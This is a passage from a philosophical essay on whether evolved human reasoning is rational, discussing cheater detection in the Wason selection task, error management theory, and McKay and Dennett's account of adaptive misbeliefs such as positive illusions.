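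Lieder and Griffiths can reply that only the theorist has to do the calculation. Selection or experience may have given the forager a good rule of thumb without her comparing it with others. The two theories still differ, however. Lieder and Griffiths keep decision theory's standard of maximising expected value, but count the time and effort of thinking against a method. Todd and Gigerenzer doubt that anyone can identify the optimum in most real situations, and ask only whether a rule works well where people use it. If thinking took no time or effort, resource rationality would tell people to switch to the most accurate method that uses all the evidence. Gigerenzer expects that a simple rule would still be the better choice in many environments, but the results of Parpart and her colleagues count against this.

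### Reasoning about cheats

Cosmides and Tooby offer another defence of evolved reasoning. They expect the mind's specialised devices to work well on the problems that shaped them, even if those devices are "invalid, useless, or harmful" elsewhere. Their main example is trade in goods and favours, which could not have evolved unless people noticed who took a benefit without giving what they owed.

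The evidence comes mostly from Wason's card task. In *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) report that 5 to 30 per cent of people choose the right cards when the rule only describes something, such as "If a person is a biologist, then that person enjoys camping". When breaking the rule means cheating, 65 to 80 per cent choose correctly. People did equally well with an unfamiliar bargain, such as "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root", so familiarity does not explain the difference. The Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, also did well.

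When people choose which cards to check for a broken social rule, they look for cheats rather than breaches of logic. In *Rethinking Rationality*, Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet describe an experiment by Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug that used the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. About 75 per cent of those taking the employee's side checked the person who had worked at the weekend and the one who had had no day off, as logic requires. More than 60 per cent of those taking the employer's side checked the person who had not worked and the one who had had a day off. Neither could have broken the rule as stated, but either might have taken a day off without earning it. In another experiment, 74 per cent of people chose the right cards when they had to find out whether a chief had cheated anyone, but only 28 per cent did when they had to find out whether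 he had been generous.

Cosmides and colleagues then changed one detail at a time. They told students about a tribal law that anyone who goes out at night must tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle, and 80 per cent found the right cards. That fell to 52 per cent when the law applied to people staying at home, and to 44 per cent when it applied to people taking out the garbage. Of the three activities, only going out is a benefit to a student. In a later experiment, the rule was that only children living in Dover City could attend its excellent high school, and people checked how four volunteers had assigned the pupils. When the volunteers were mothers who might have favoured their own children, 68 per cent of people found the right cards, compared with 45 per cent when the volunteers were angry and wanted to cause chaos, and 27 per cent when they were absent-minded old ladies.

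### Fodor's objection

Fodor (2000), in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, called the effect an artefact of the materials. He argued that the rules about biologists and tattoos differ in logical structure as well as subject, because the first states a fact and the second says what people must do. Suppose a rule says that people under 18 are required to drink coke. On Fodor's analysis, the rule requires coke, so even someone with no evolved talent for catching cheats can easily see that they should check anyone drinking something else.

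Cosmides and Tooby, in *When Falsification Strikes*, answer with experiments that keep the structure the same. Philip Beaman had tested Fodor's idea by adding words such as "it is a requirement" to two rules. This raised the share of people who turned over the crucial card from 25 to 40 per cent for a rule about letters and numbers, and from 65 to 90 per cent for the rule about under-age drinking. The subject of the rule therefore made more difference than the wording. Cosmides and Tooby then gave people Fodor's own rule about coke twice, changing only the drink on the crucial card. When it was beer, 76 per cent turned it over, but when it was milk, only 53 per cent did, although milk breaks the rule just as much.

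These results show that logical structure doesn't explain the whole effect, but they are weaker evidence that selection built a device for catching cheats. By Cosmides and Tooby's account, Fodor replied that his grandmother could have predicted that people would be keener to check on a benefit than on a chore. He had a point, since anyone who has lived among people knows they break rules to get things they want. Cosmides and Tooby also cite a case in which brain damage impaired the ability to spot cheats but not the ability to spot people neglecting a safety rule. This suggests that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, but a stroke can also destroy the ability to read, which nobody thinks is an adaptation, and leave speech intact.

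Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, doubt that the card task can show whether people have an evolved ability to catch cheats. They think people choose the cards that seem relevant once they have understood the question, and do little reasoning about them. In one of their problems, a prince boasts that if a person in his country is of working age, then that person has a job. Seventy per cent of people correctly checked the person of working age and the person without a job. When the prince said instead that people over 65 have no job, only 25 per cent chose the right cards. Nobody is cheating in either version, but the first makes people think at once of the unemployed. Sperber and Girotto do not deny that people may have an evolved ability to catch cheats, but they say nobody has yet tested for it properly.

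### Objections to the cheaper standard

Even if selection gave people excellent specialised methods, people might use them on the wrong problems. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that our ancestors met probabilities as counts of events, such as five successful hunts out of twenty. When they gave Stanford students a problem about a medical test for a rare disease, 12 per cent answered correctly if it used percentages and asked about a single patient, and 76 per cent if it used numbers of people. In another laboratory, the share of people who made the Linda error fell from 91 to 22 per cent when the question was how many of 200 such women were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers.

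Asking people for counts does not always prevent errors, however. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of text would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as their next-to-last letter. The typical estimate for "ing" was about three times as high, although every word ending in "ing" has "n" as its next-to-last letter. Samuels and colleagues suggest that the mind may contain a good method for such problems but regularly fail to apply it. The error would then be more than a slip, because the part of the mind that chooses between methods would be working as usual.

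A method can also stop working well when the world changes. Stich's toad swallowing shot is an extreme case, but the recognition rule has a similar weakness. Recognising a city is a good sign that it is large, because people talk more about large cities. Recognising a brand of medicine may only be a sign that its maker bought advertisements, so the same rule can mislead someone who trusts the familiar brand. Since selection could work only in past environments, it cannot guarantee that a method is ecologically rational today.

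Those who change the standard may also be conceding what the critics of human reasoning said. Gigerenzer and Goldstein admit that take the best involves a "flagrant violation of the traditional standards of rationality". Some of its variants produce contradictions. Suppose that, of three towns, only Ashby has a football team, only Barton has a university and only Corley has a fast train. Someone who picks cues at random might judge Ashby larger than Barton because of the team, Barton larger than Corley because of the university, and Corley larger than Ashby because of the train. These judgements cannot all be true. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think that this matters little if the method is usually right, and for quick guesses about towns they seem to be correct. But they agree with the critics that such reasoning fails by the standard the critics were using.

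The effort of thinking also doesn't excuse every error. The students who made the Linda error, some of whom had money at stake, could have found the right answer with a little more thought. A defender could reply that they had no easy way of knowing the problem needed more thought, which may be true but needs evidence.

The hardest problem for resource rationality is that a theorist who can freely choose how many units to deduct for using a method can make almost any behaviour optimal. Suppose the forager uses method B for a tree where a right answer is worth 500 units. With the original deductions this is a mistake, because A would yield 465 units and B only 423. But if the theorist decides that the deduction for A should be 60 units instead of 10, A yields only 415 and her choice becomes optimal. Simon made a similar complaint about his own idea of limited rationality, saying that one could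 "fit a lot of things into it by foresight and hindsight".

If a theorist infers how burdensome thinking is from how little people think, the same behaviour cannot also be evidence that they think the right amount. Researchers can avoid this circularity by setting the penalties for time and errors before they look at the behaviour, as Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues did in two experiments on anchoring published in 2018. As the theory predicts, people moved further from their starting guess when the penalty for errors was higher, and less far when the penalty for time was higher. This is good evidence that people adjust their effort to the stakes, but the adjustment could still fall well short of the optimum. Everyday thinking is harder to test because nobody has set such penalties for it.

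## Whether unequal costs of error distort beliefs or only actions

In the honey tree example, all wrong answers were equally useless, but often one mistake is far worse than the opposite one. Someone who mistakes a stick for a snake and jumps away wastes a little energy, but someone who mistakes a snake for a stick and steps on it may die. Some psychologists argue that natural selection has therefore shaped minds to lean towards the less harmful mistake. This counts against the claim that selection favours true beliefs if it leads people to hold false ones, such as that snakes are more common than they are. It doesn't if people are only quicker to jump, because they can jump while thinking the object is probably a stick.

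### When it pays to run

Suppose a woman hears a rustle in the grass that may come from a lion, and let p be the probability that it does. If she runs and there is no lion, she has responded to a false alarm and loses F. If she stays and there is a lion, she has missed it and loses M. F and M measure how much worse each mistake is than the right response would have been. On average she loses (1 − p) × F by running and p × M by staying, so she does better to run when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

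p > F / (F + M).

Suppose someone hears a rustle that has a 2 per cent chance of being a lion. If running from a harmless rustle does her 1 unit of harm and staying when there is a lion does 99, she should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. Over 100 such rustles, she would suffer 98 units of harm by always running and 198 by always staying, so she should always run, although 98 of her 100 alarms will be false. Never running would reduce her mistakes to two, but they could kill her.

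When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, so she should act on whatever is more probable. The threshold falls to 33 per cent if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, to 20 per cent if it is four times as bad, and to 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, derive essentially the same rule and point out that a modest inequality already changes behaviour a great deal, while increasing an already large one adds comparatively little.

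The American psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applies this reasoning to the body's defences in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*. He imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not clearly a lion. Fleeing uses 300 kilocalories, and an attack does damage equivalent to 300,000. The impala uses the 300 even when the lion is real, so failing to flee from a lion is worse than fleeing by 299,700, and the formula gives a threshold of exactly one in a thousand. Of every 1,000 flights from noises at that threshold, 999 will be unnecessary. Across all its flights the proportion would be lower, because louder noises come from lions more often.

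Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with an alarm that goes off when they burn toast so that it will also go off in a fire. It applies to vomiting, coughing, pain and anxiety as well as flight. Most food contains a few molecules of some toxin, so an animal that vomited at the slightest trace would vomit after most meals, but one that vomited too rarely might die of poisoning. The principle also helps explain why doctors can usually suppress such defences safely but occasionally do harm, as when codeine stops a cough and the patient develops pneumonia. In a later summary, *The smoke detector principle* (2018), Nesse adds that better information allows fewer false alarms without any loss of safety.

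People can cough without believing anything, and smoke alarms have no beliefs. The smoke detector principle therefore explains why needless alarms are common, but it does not imply that people who raise them are mistaken about the danger.

### Reading other people's intentions

In *Error Management Theory* (2000), the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss extend the reasoning to human judgement. They argue that whenever one of two opposite mistakes was regularly more harmful to fitness during human evolution, selection should have produced ways of judging that lean towards the other, even if people then make more mistakes in total. They expect such biases to be common because they think it extremely unlikely that two opposite mistakes were ever equally harmful.

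Haselton and Buss tested the theory on courtship. An ancestral man who wrongly thought a woman was interested in him lost some time and effort, but one who missed a woman's interest lost a chance to have children. They therefore expected men to overestimate women's sexual interest. A woman who wrongly trusted a man's commitment might have had to raise a child alone, but if she wrongly doubted it, he might only have had to court her for longer. So they expected women to underestimate men's commitment.

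Nobody can measure an intention directly. A woman may understate her own sexual interest to protect her reputation and overstate other women's because they are her rivals. Haselton and Buss assumed the truth lies between what women report about themselves and what they report about other women. They counted men as probably mistaken only if men's estimates fell outside that range, and they applied the same test to women's estimates of men.

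In Haselton and Buss's first study, 217 students rated statements from 1 to 7. Women agreed more strongly than men that men avoid commitment (4.52 vs. 3.96). Men saw more sexual interest than women did in acts such as smiling at someone at a party (3.70 vs. 3.39), but they did so whether a woman or a man was smiling. Haselton and Buss admitted that some questions were leading and that question order might have affected the answers.

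They corrected these faults in a second study, with 289 students and a scale from −3 to +3. The average ratings in one part were:

| What students rated | Rating by the other sex | Rating by the same sex, of others | Rating of themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's sexual interest | 0.12 | −0.34 | −1.69 |
| Men's commitment | −1.27 | −0.99 | 0.55 |
| Men's sexual interest | 1.01 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
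| Women's commitment | 1.29 | 1.17 | 2.04 |

Men rated women's sexual interest higher than women did in either of their ratings, and women rated men's commitment lower than men did in either of theirs. For the other two questions, the other sex's ratings fell between the two same-sex ratings. Haselton and Buss had predicted this pattern, and a general tendency for men to exaggerate would not easily explain it.

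Yet the range between women's ratings of themselves and of other women is wide, at 1.35 points, while men's ratings exceed the higher of the two by only 0.46. If women also understate other women's interest a little, much of the men's apparent error would disappear. Likewise, women doubted men's commitment only slightly more than men doubted one another's.

Haselton and Buss also reasoned that the bias should vanish when a man judges his sister, since he has no sexual opportunity to miss. The 59 men with full sisters rated their sisters' sexual interest in others at −1.03 on average, compared with 0.02 for women in general on the same questions. But women also rated their brothers' interest much lower than other men's (−0.50 compared with 1.37), and even lower than men rated their own, which the theory had not predicted. Haselton and Buss acknowledge that people may simply avoid thinking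 of their siblings in this way. They suggest a better test would be to check whether men also overestimate the sexual interest of women past childbearing age.

### How the courtship findings have fared

Later researchers have found similar differences between men's and women's judgements, but they disagree about the cause. Carin Perilloux and Robert Kurzban argued in 2015 that men may be roughly right, because women understate their interest when they report it. In 2017 Damian Murray, Haselton and others tested the competing explanations in a preregistered study and concluded that men do overestimate women's interest.

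Another possibility is that people assume others feel as they do. *Misperception of Romantic and Sexual Interests* compares this explanation with error management theory in two studies. In the second, men overestimated women's romantic interest and women underestimated men's, but only in one kind of pair. In both studies, participants' own interest strongly predicted how far they misjudged the other person's.

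A larger 2020 study by Anthony Lee and colleagues points the same way. In it, 1,226 speed daters rated their own sexual interest in each partner and the interest they thought the partner had in them. Men tended to overestimate their partners' interest and women to underestimate it, but the difference became negligible once the researchers accounted for how open each person was to casual sex and how much each person projected their own interest onto partners.

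Haselton and Buss rejected projection because men in their study rated women, other men and themselves differently. This seems a weak reason, since a man who is attracted to one woman may think the attraction mutual without thinking that everyone resembles him. A defender of the theory could reply that selection produced the bias through projection, since projection makes a man optimistic about just those women he would regret missing. But women project too, and if projection and differences in interest account for the results, there is no need to suppose that men evolved a special way of reading women's intentions.

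### Caution without false belief

Error management theory also covers cases unrelated to sex. In 2001 the psychologist John Neuhoff reported that people judge an approaching sound to be closer than a receding one that is equally far away. Since it is usually better to be ready for an approaching object slightly too soon than slightly too late, selection might have favoured this error.

McKay and Efferson answer that it would be better still to hear the distance correctly and get ready early. Suppose a man needs three seconds to get out of a boulder's path, and he hears it as two seconds closer than it is. If he moves when he thinks he has four seconds left, he really has six. A man who hears it correctly and habitually moves with six seconds left will be just as safe. He will also be better at throwing something at whatever is approaching, because an error that is harmless when dodging would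 spoil a throw.

McKay and Dennett raise the same objection with an everyday example. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost certain that nothing is coming. They need not believe that a car is coming, only that one might be, and this belief is true even if the road is empty. If they had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, they might well bet that none was, because the two possible mistakes would then be equally bad. They look because looking takes a second and not looking may kill them. McKay and Dennett conclude that a policy of the form "when in doubt, do x" could often be enough, so selection would not need to instil a false belief.

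McKay and Efferson give the example of a film star who knows that exactly 2 per cent of women would welcome his advances. If a missed opportunity is so much worse than a slap that he should act whenever the chance exceeds 1 per cent, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98 times in 100. He may look conceited, but he has no false beliefs about his appeal.

Accurate beliefs are also more useful when circumstances change. Suppose the woman in the grass is carrying a heavy load of food that she would have to drop if she ran, so that she loses 10 units in a false alarm instead of 1. She still loses 99 in a miss, so the threshold for running rises to about 9 per cent. If she knows that the chance of a lion is 2 per cent, she will now stay, and lose about 2 units on average. If she believes that it is 20 per cent, she will run and lose nearly 10. Her exaggerated belief did no harm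 when she lost only 1 unit in a false alarm, because she would have run anyway. A false belief could protect only someone who ignores the size of the losses, such as a woman who runs only when she thinks that a lion is more likely than not.

How readily a person should raise the alarm can depend on how many others are present. In the simulations in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, individuals who faced unequal costs of error adjusted their initial bias to the size of the group. In a large group, someone who starts with a strong bias towards alarm can easily set off a false cascade, in which people flee because others are fleeing. A fixed tendency to overestimate the danger would make this adjustment harder.

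Cautious behaviour is therefore poor evidence of distorted belief. McKay and Efferson show this with a model in which three beliefs affect how readily someone acts. Suppose three people run from a rustle that has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being a lion. One wrongly thinks the chance is 2 per cent. Another knows the true chance but thinks a miss would be 300 times as bad as a false alarm. The third used to think the local lions were tame but is now convinced they are not. Someone who only watches them run cannot tell which one is wrong about the rustle.

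McKay and Efferson complain that supporters of error management theory blur this distinction, and quote a later statement of the theory that defines adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. By that definition, the film star believes that every woman he meets wants him, but he doesn't actually believe this. If the theory is only that people avoid the more costly mistake, it is almost certainly right, but economists' standard theory of rational choice already implies it. McKay and Efferson think the theory adds something new only if it means that beliefs themselves depart systematically from what the evidence supports, and that such departures can raise fitness by producing the right behaviour.

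The courtship studies are more relevant to this claim than cautious behaviour is, because students rated what other people wanted and did not decide whether to approach anyone. McKay and Efferson accept that such ratings suggest a real difference in belief. But they add that men and women may bring different experience to the same scene, and so reach different conclusions without either reasoning badly. Suppose a man initially thinks a woman is 40 per cent likely to be interested, while a female observer thinks she is 10 per cent likely to be. They then see four independent signs, each three times as likely if she is not interested as if she is. If both revise their estimates correctly, the man's falls to 0.8 per cent and the observer's to 0.1 per cent. Estimates that stayed far apart after a great deal of shared evidence would be a better sign of bias.

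### Why selection might bias the belief anyway

McKay and Efferson conclude that error management theory needs a further assumption, that something prevents people from forming accurate estimates. For instance, the brain circuits required might use too much energy, or greater accuracy about one subject might reduce accuracy about another. The second suggestion fits badly with Cosmides and Tooby's view that the mind is a collection of specialised devices, because selection could then improve each device without disturbing the rest. Many supporters of error management theory are evolutionary psychologists who hold some version of that view.

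In a 2009 reply to McKay and Dennett, Haselton and Buss agree that biased action could achieve the same result without biased belief, but deny that this shows which of the two selection produced. Similarly, dogs cool themselves by panting, but that doesn't show that humans lack sweat glands. Haselton and Buss suggest that a man's false belief that a woman is interested in him could motivate him to court her, calm his fear of rejection, and give him confidence that makes her interested.

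McKay and Dennett, in *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief*, find the first two suggestions unconvincing. A policy of approaching whenever there is some chance would motivate him just as well, and it is not clear why selection would first produce a fear of rejection and then a false belief to calm it. They find the third more promising, since a policy might not make him seem as confident as a sincere belief would. This is a special case, however, because confidence may win over a person but does not affect whether the thing in the grass is a lion.

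*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) offers more general reasons why selection might distort beliefs. People seldom know how likely or how harmful each mistake is, and working out the best response each time would be laborious and prone to error. A distorted belief might take fewer resources to produce, allow a faster response, or evolve more easily from existing abilities. Selection also cannot take a population through worse designs to reach a better one, so a crude bias may persist even though an accurate estimate combined with a cautious policy would work better.

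The argument from speed is weaker than it looks. Someone who has to weigh the risks before jumping away from a snake may well be too late. But a smoke alarm responds instantly because it has a low threshold, without having any beliefs about fires. Selection could likewise have made people jump at anything long and thin without making them believe it was a snake. The argument that a biased belief was easier to evolve is better, but hard to test. McKay and Dennett say the question will remain unsettled until someone compares the mechanisms the brain has and how hard they would have been to evolve.

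Johnson and colleagues also claim that error management biases should be "pervasive and the norm", since the two possible mistakes in any kind of decision will almost never have had equal costs. This supports the view that unequal costs affect most behaviour, but not that they distort most beliefs. Some of the models they cite do not involve beliefs. The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko, for example, showed in 2009 that selection can favour animals that often respond to a harmless noise as if it were a predator, provided that the occasional correct response brings a large benefit. They deliberately assumed nothing about mental processes, so their result applies to bacteria as well as people.

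The objection that an animal can be cautious without false beliefs is strongest for creatures that can weigh what to do separately from what they believe, which simpler animals may not be able to do. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, imagine distant ancestors without separate beliefs and desires, in which a belief alone was enough to prompt an action. If such an animal flees when, and only when, it believes a lion is present, it can be cautious only by forming that belief on slight evidence, and most of those beliefs will be false.

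Roche and Sober first use their model to show that if all the animals in a population form beliefs about the same question, and a true belief always benefits an animal more than a false one, then the animals that make fewer mistakes are fitter. But animals may also differ in which questions they can ask. Roche and Sober compare two frogs that live among flies and airgun pellets. The safe frog can tell only whether something is a "fly or pellet". It is never wrong about this, and it eats everything that is. The risky frog tries to tell flies from pellets, sometimes wrongly, and eats only what it takes for a fly.

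Suppose that, of 100 objects, 50 are flies, 10 are pellets and 40 are neither. A fly is worth 2 units and swallowing a pellet costs 5. The safe frog eats all the flies and all the pellets and gains 100 − 50 = 50. If the risky frog mistakes one fly in ten for a pellet and one pellet in ten for a fly, it eats 45 flies and one pellet and gains 90 − 5 = 85. It has formed six false beliefs and the safe frog none, but it is much better fed. In general, the risky frog does better when

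c × s₂ × (1 − e₂) > b × s₁ × e₁,

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of flies and pellets, e₁ and e₂ are the chances of mistaking a fly for a pellet and a pellet for a fly, b is the value of a fly and c the cost of a pellet. The left side is what the risky frog saves by refusing pellets, and the right side is what it loses by refusing flies.

Roche and Sober show that the risky frog can win even if it is nearly always wrong. In their example, pellets are five times as common as flies, and a frog gains 2 units from eating a fly and loses 80 from eating a pellet. The risky frog beats a safe frog that always eats as long as it errs less than 200 times in 201. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a frog in such a place should not eat small dark objects at all. Roche and Sober mention that the safe frog could instead always refuse the food, which would change their condition. The risky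 frog in this example would then win only if it erred less than once in 201 times.

With more ordinary numbers, however, an animal that draws finer distinctions than its senses can always support will make mistakes but may still do better than one that never commits itself. The risky frog errs in both directions, so its mistakes are not a bias towards caution. They also depend on its beliefs being all or nothing. A frog that could judge an object 90 per cent likely to be a fly could make the same distinctions and choices without believing anything false.

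### Telling a biased belief from a biased action

McKay and Efferson propose designing experiments so that the payoffs would lead someone with accurate beliefs to act differently from someone with the suspected bias. Their example is a computer game that Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett used in 2009 to study the "hot hand", the expectation that successes come in streaks. Players searched for things such as fruit and, after each find or failure, predicted whether the next attempt would succeed. Wilke and Barrett paid the same amount for every correct prediction, so neither mistake was worse than the other. Players expected streaks even though the sequence was as random as coin tosses, and they did not learn otherwise as the game went on.

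Equal payment removes any reason for caution, so this seems to show a false belief. But McKay and Efferson point out that when the sequence is random, no way of guessing is better than any other, so a player who knew this could still have followed streaks. They suggest telling players in advance that there will be exactly 50 successes and 50 failures. If the first two attempts succeed, 48 successes remain among 98 attempts, so an accurate player should predict a failure. Another method is to toss two coins in turn, one biased towards heads and the other towards tails, so that success and failure tend to alternate. Players who still followed streaks would then lose money, and their behaviour would be strong evidence of a mistaken belief.

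Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate the effects of the costs of errors in the current choice from those of an evolved bias. In their model, people choose between two options using imperfect information about which is right. The two mistakes may have unequal costs, and people may also misread the information in a way that favours one conclusion. Unequal costs strongly affect choices whether or not beliefs are accurate. Misreading the information distorts beliefs, but unless the bias is strong, beliefs often still move towards the truth as evidence accumulates.

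Efferson and colleagues then ran an experiment with the same structure. When one mistake cost more than the other, participants made the less costly one more often, as they should have. Some participants also received a cue meant to activate a supposed evolved tendency to detect living agents too readily, as when a hiker takes a boulder for a bear. The cue had no detectable effect on their choices. This is some evidence that such a bias does not easily take control of behaviour, but it is not conclusive. The cue may have failed to activate the tendency, and the model implies that a moderate bias in belief could be hard to detect in people's choices.

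The same principle could settle the case of the snake and the stick. An experimenter could briefly show people pictures of both and ask them to identify each one, first with a much larger fine for missing a snake and then with equal fines for both mistakes. Someone who sees the pictures accurately but answers cautiously would report many false snakes in the first round but not in the second. Someone whose judgement is distorted would still report too many in the second round and lose money. The experimenter would also need to check that participants had understood the change in fines and were not continuing out of habit, perhaps by asking them to bet on how many pictures had shown snakes.

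## Whether a false belief can itself be an adaptation

An animal that judges danger accurately and acts early does not need false beliefs to keep it safe, but a false belief might do something that no cautious policy could. In 2009, Dennett and the psychologist Ryan McKay looked for such beliefs. Dennett had spent decades defending the presumption that evolved creatures mostly believe truths, so he was testing his own position. He and McKay concluded that there was probably one kind of exception.

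### Faults, side effects and design features

McKay and Dennett call any belief that is at least partly false a misbelief. They sort misbeliefs by comparing minds with manufactured goods. A watch that loses ten seconds a day is faulty if its maker advertised better accuracy. One that loses a second a day, within the advertised limits, is working properly, although it is slightly wrong. A North American DVD player that can't play European discs may annoy its owner, but its maker designed it that way.

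Some misbeliefs come from a malfunction, like the wrong time on a faulty watch. In 2001 the psychologist Nora Breen and her colleagues described two patients with progressive dementia who each mistook their own reflection for a stranger. One had trouble processing faces, and the other no longer understood how mirrors work. Other people with these impairments don't form this belief, so Breen and her colleagues suggested that a second fault had left the patients unable to reject an absurd explanation.

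Other misbeliefs arise in a mind that is working normally. A careful person may believe a skilled liar, just as healthy eyes see a straight stick as bent when it is partly underwater. Such errors persist under natural selection because avoiding them would be impossible or take too many resources, but the errors themselves don't help the organism survive or reproduce.

A misbelief is a design feature only if people have a tendency to form it because it helped their ancestors. McKay and Dennett set several tests for this, one of which is that the belief must have helped regularly. Stich imagined a man called Harry who correctly believed that his flight left at 7.45, caught it and died when it crashed. A false belief about the time would have saved him, but selection cannot act on a single accident.

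An adaptive false belief must also be a real belief. Visitors to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon may tremble even though they know it will hold them. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls such automatic, belief-like reactions aliefs, and McKay and Dennett exclude them along with cautious policies.

Finally, the misbelief must be useful in itself. Some car mirrors make other vehicles look farther away than they are, but drivers benefit from the wider view, not from the distortion that comes with it. False alarms fail this test too, since a smoke detector that caught every fire without them would be better. In their reply to critics, McKay and Dennett added that the benefit must go to the believer, which excludes most beliefs produced by successful lies, and that it must be reproductive success, not just comfort.

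### Why a mind should learn to discount a repeated falsehood

McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that secretly sets itself ten minutes ahead every night. Its owner would get up earlier because he was wrong about the time, so his false belief would itself be useful. But once he noticed, he would subtract ten minutes and go back to sleep.

They think any systematic falsehood in the mind faces this problem. Quine and Joseph Ullian pointed out that if people lied most of the time, listeners could learn as much as they do now by silently adding "not" to every statement. Similarly, people who wear lenses that distort their vision or turn it upside down blunder about at first, but move normally within a few days.

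Suppose a man feels able to lift 60 kilos when his limit is 50. After enough failures, he will learn that this feeling goes with sacks of 50 kilos and choose his sacks accordingly. The feeling may persist, but it will no longer mislead him. A false belief can keep affecting behaviour only if whatever uses it can neither trace its errors to their source nor adjust for them. McKay and Dennett think some signals within the nervous system meet this condition, such as signals of how far a muscle has stretched, but these are not beliefs of the whole person.

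The argument is strong for beliefs that experience tests often and clearly, and much weaker for others. Talmont-Kaminski, a philosopher who commented on the article, observed that some claims are hard to check because they concern invisible beings or because a community forbids investigating them. Social politeness can also leave a false belief uncorrected, as when friends don't tell a man that he overrates his charm, and he may go on believing it for years.

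### Delusions that protect and gods that watch

Some boat engines have a metal pin designed to break when the propeller hits a log, which saves more expensive parts. McKay and Dennett ask whether the mind's means of checking beliefs could similarly break down under extreme distress and allow a comforting delusion. They describe a musician, left quadriplegic by a car accident, who insisted that his former partner was still faithful to him, although the partner had cut off all contact and begun a new relationship. According to the case report, this belief protected him from an overwhelming loss.

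The belief may well have comforted him, but he had also suffered severe head injuries, so it could have resulted from damaged judgement and had no protective purpose. Comfort also does not show that such delusions helped anyone's ancestors to leave more descendants. Some philosophers also doubt that delusions are beliefs, because people who say that an impostor has replaced a loved one rarely report the loved one missing. Mishara and Corlett replied that a delusion in schizophrenia may end a period of growing confusion and let the patient carry on with habitual activities. That could help someone survive, but they did not show that it helped enough for selection to favour delusions.

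Religious belief is a more serious candidate. The political scientist Dominic Johnson and the psychologist Jesse Bering argued that cheating became more dangerous once people could talk, because a witness could tell everyone else. Someone who wrongly thought that a god was watching would lose a few chances to cheat, but would be less likely to get caught, which would do much more harm. McKay and Dennett answer that selection could have made people cautious, or made them overestimate the risk of discovery, without any belief in gods. But they grant that if people already believed in gods for other reasons, selection might have made use of that belief.

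They found the evidence inconclusive. Johnson compared 186 societies and found that belief in powerful gods who care about morality was associated with larger societies and, on some measures, greater obedience to rules. This correlation does not show whether the belief produced the cooperation. In an experiment by the psychologists Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan, people who had unscrambled sentences containing words such as "God" and "prophet" then gave more money to an anonymous stranger. But people whose sentences contained words such as "civic" and "jury" were about as generous, so the religious words may have had their effect without making anyone feel watched. When Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough repeated the experiment in 2015 with a much larger sample, the religious words had no detectable effect.

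Johnson objected that religion takes so much time and effort that selection would have eliminated it if it brought no benefit. But a religion might spread because it leads people to pass it on, as a cold spreads without benefiting its carriers. In their reply, McKay and Dennett accepted that religious beliefs might prove to be useful misbeliefs produced by cultural evolution, and said they were waiting for evidence that believers had an advantage.

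### The evidence for positive illusions

McKay and Dennett accepted one candidate, which the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown called positive illusions in 1988. Taylor and Brown reported that mentally healthy people tend to overrate themselves, exaggerate their control over events and be too optimistic about the future. The best-known figures come from a survey of 828,516 American high-school students taking a college entrance test. Seventy per cent rated their leadership ability above average, and 2 per cent rated it below average. A quarter put themselves in the top 1 per cent for getting along with others.

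People also overrate those they love. In one study that McKay and Dennett cite, 95 per cent of people judged their partner more favourably than the average partner on qualities such as intelligence and humour. In another, 86 per cent of parents rated their child as having more good qualities than the average child, and those who did so more strongly were more satisfied as parents. McKay and Dennett suggest that such illusions keep couples together and encourage parents to look after their children. The belief would have this effect even if the child was ordinary and the belief therefore false, so selection would have favoured a tendency to believe good things of one's children without much evidence.

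Their other evidence concerns health. In the late 1980s, Taylor and her colleagues studied gay men who had received a diagnosis of AIDS about a year earlier. Two thirds died before the study ended. The men who most realistically accepted their approaching death typically died nine months earlier than the others, even after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and the men's own reports of their health. McKay and Dennett think that unrealistic hope may calm the body's stress response, which does damage when it lasts too long.

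This evidence is suggestive, but some of the men may have accepted death because they sensed a decline that the measures missed. Hope also does not seem to prolong life in every illness. In 2007 James Coyne and his colleagues reported that emotional well-being did not predict survival among 1,093 patients with head and neck cancer, though well-being is not the same as illusion. Millikan doubted that extra months of life for a dying person would have increased reproductive success, since caring for the person could have burdened relatives.

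McKay and Dennett accept the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's suggestion that the body holds back some of its defences until there are signs that help has arrived, and that a placebo works by imitating such a sign. They therefore count a patient's false belief in the placebo as a by-product. But a dying man's unfounded hope could work in the same way, and they do not explain why it should count as a design feature when faith in a placebo does not.

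### Do people really overrate themselves?

Most people can be better than average. Suppose nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten. The average is one accident, so nine of the ten drivers are safer than average and would be right to think so. Cokely and Feltz pointed out that real accidents are distributed somewhat like this. McKay and Dennett replied that people also rate themselves above average on qualities that are more evenly distributed.

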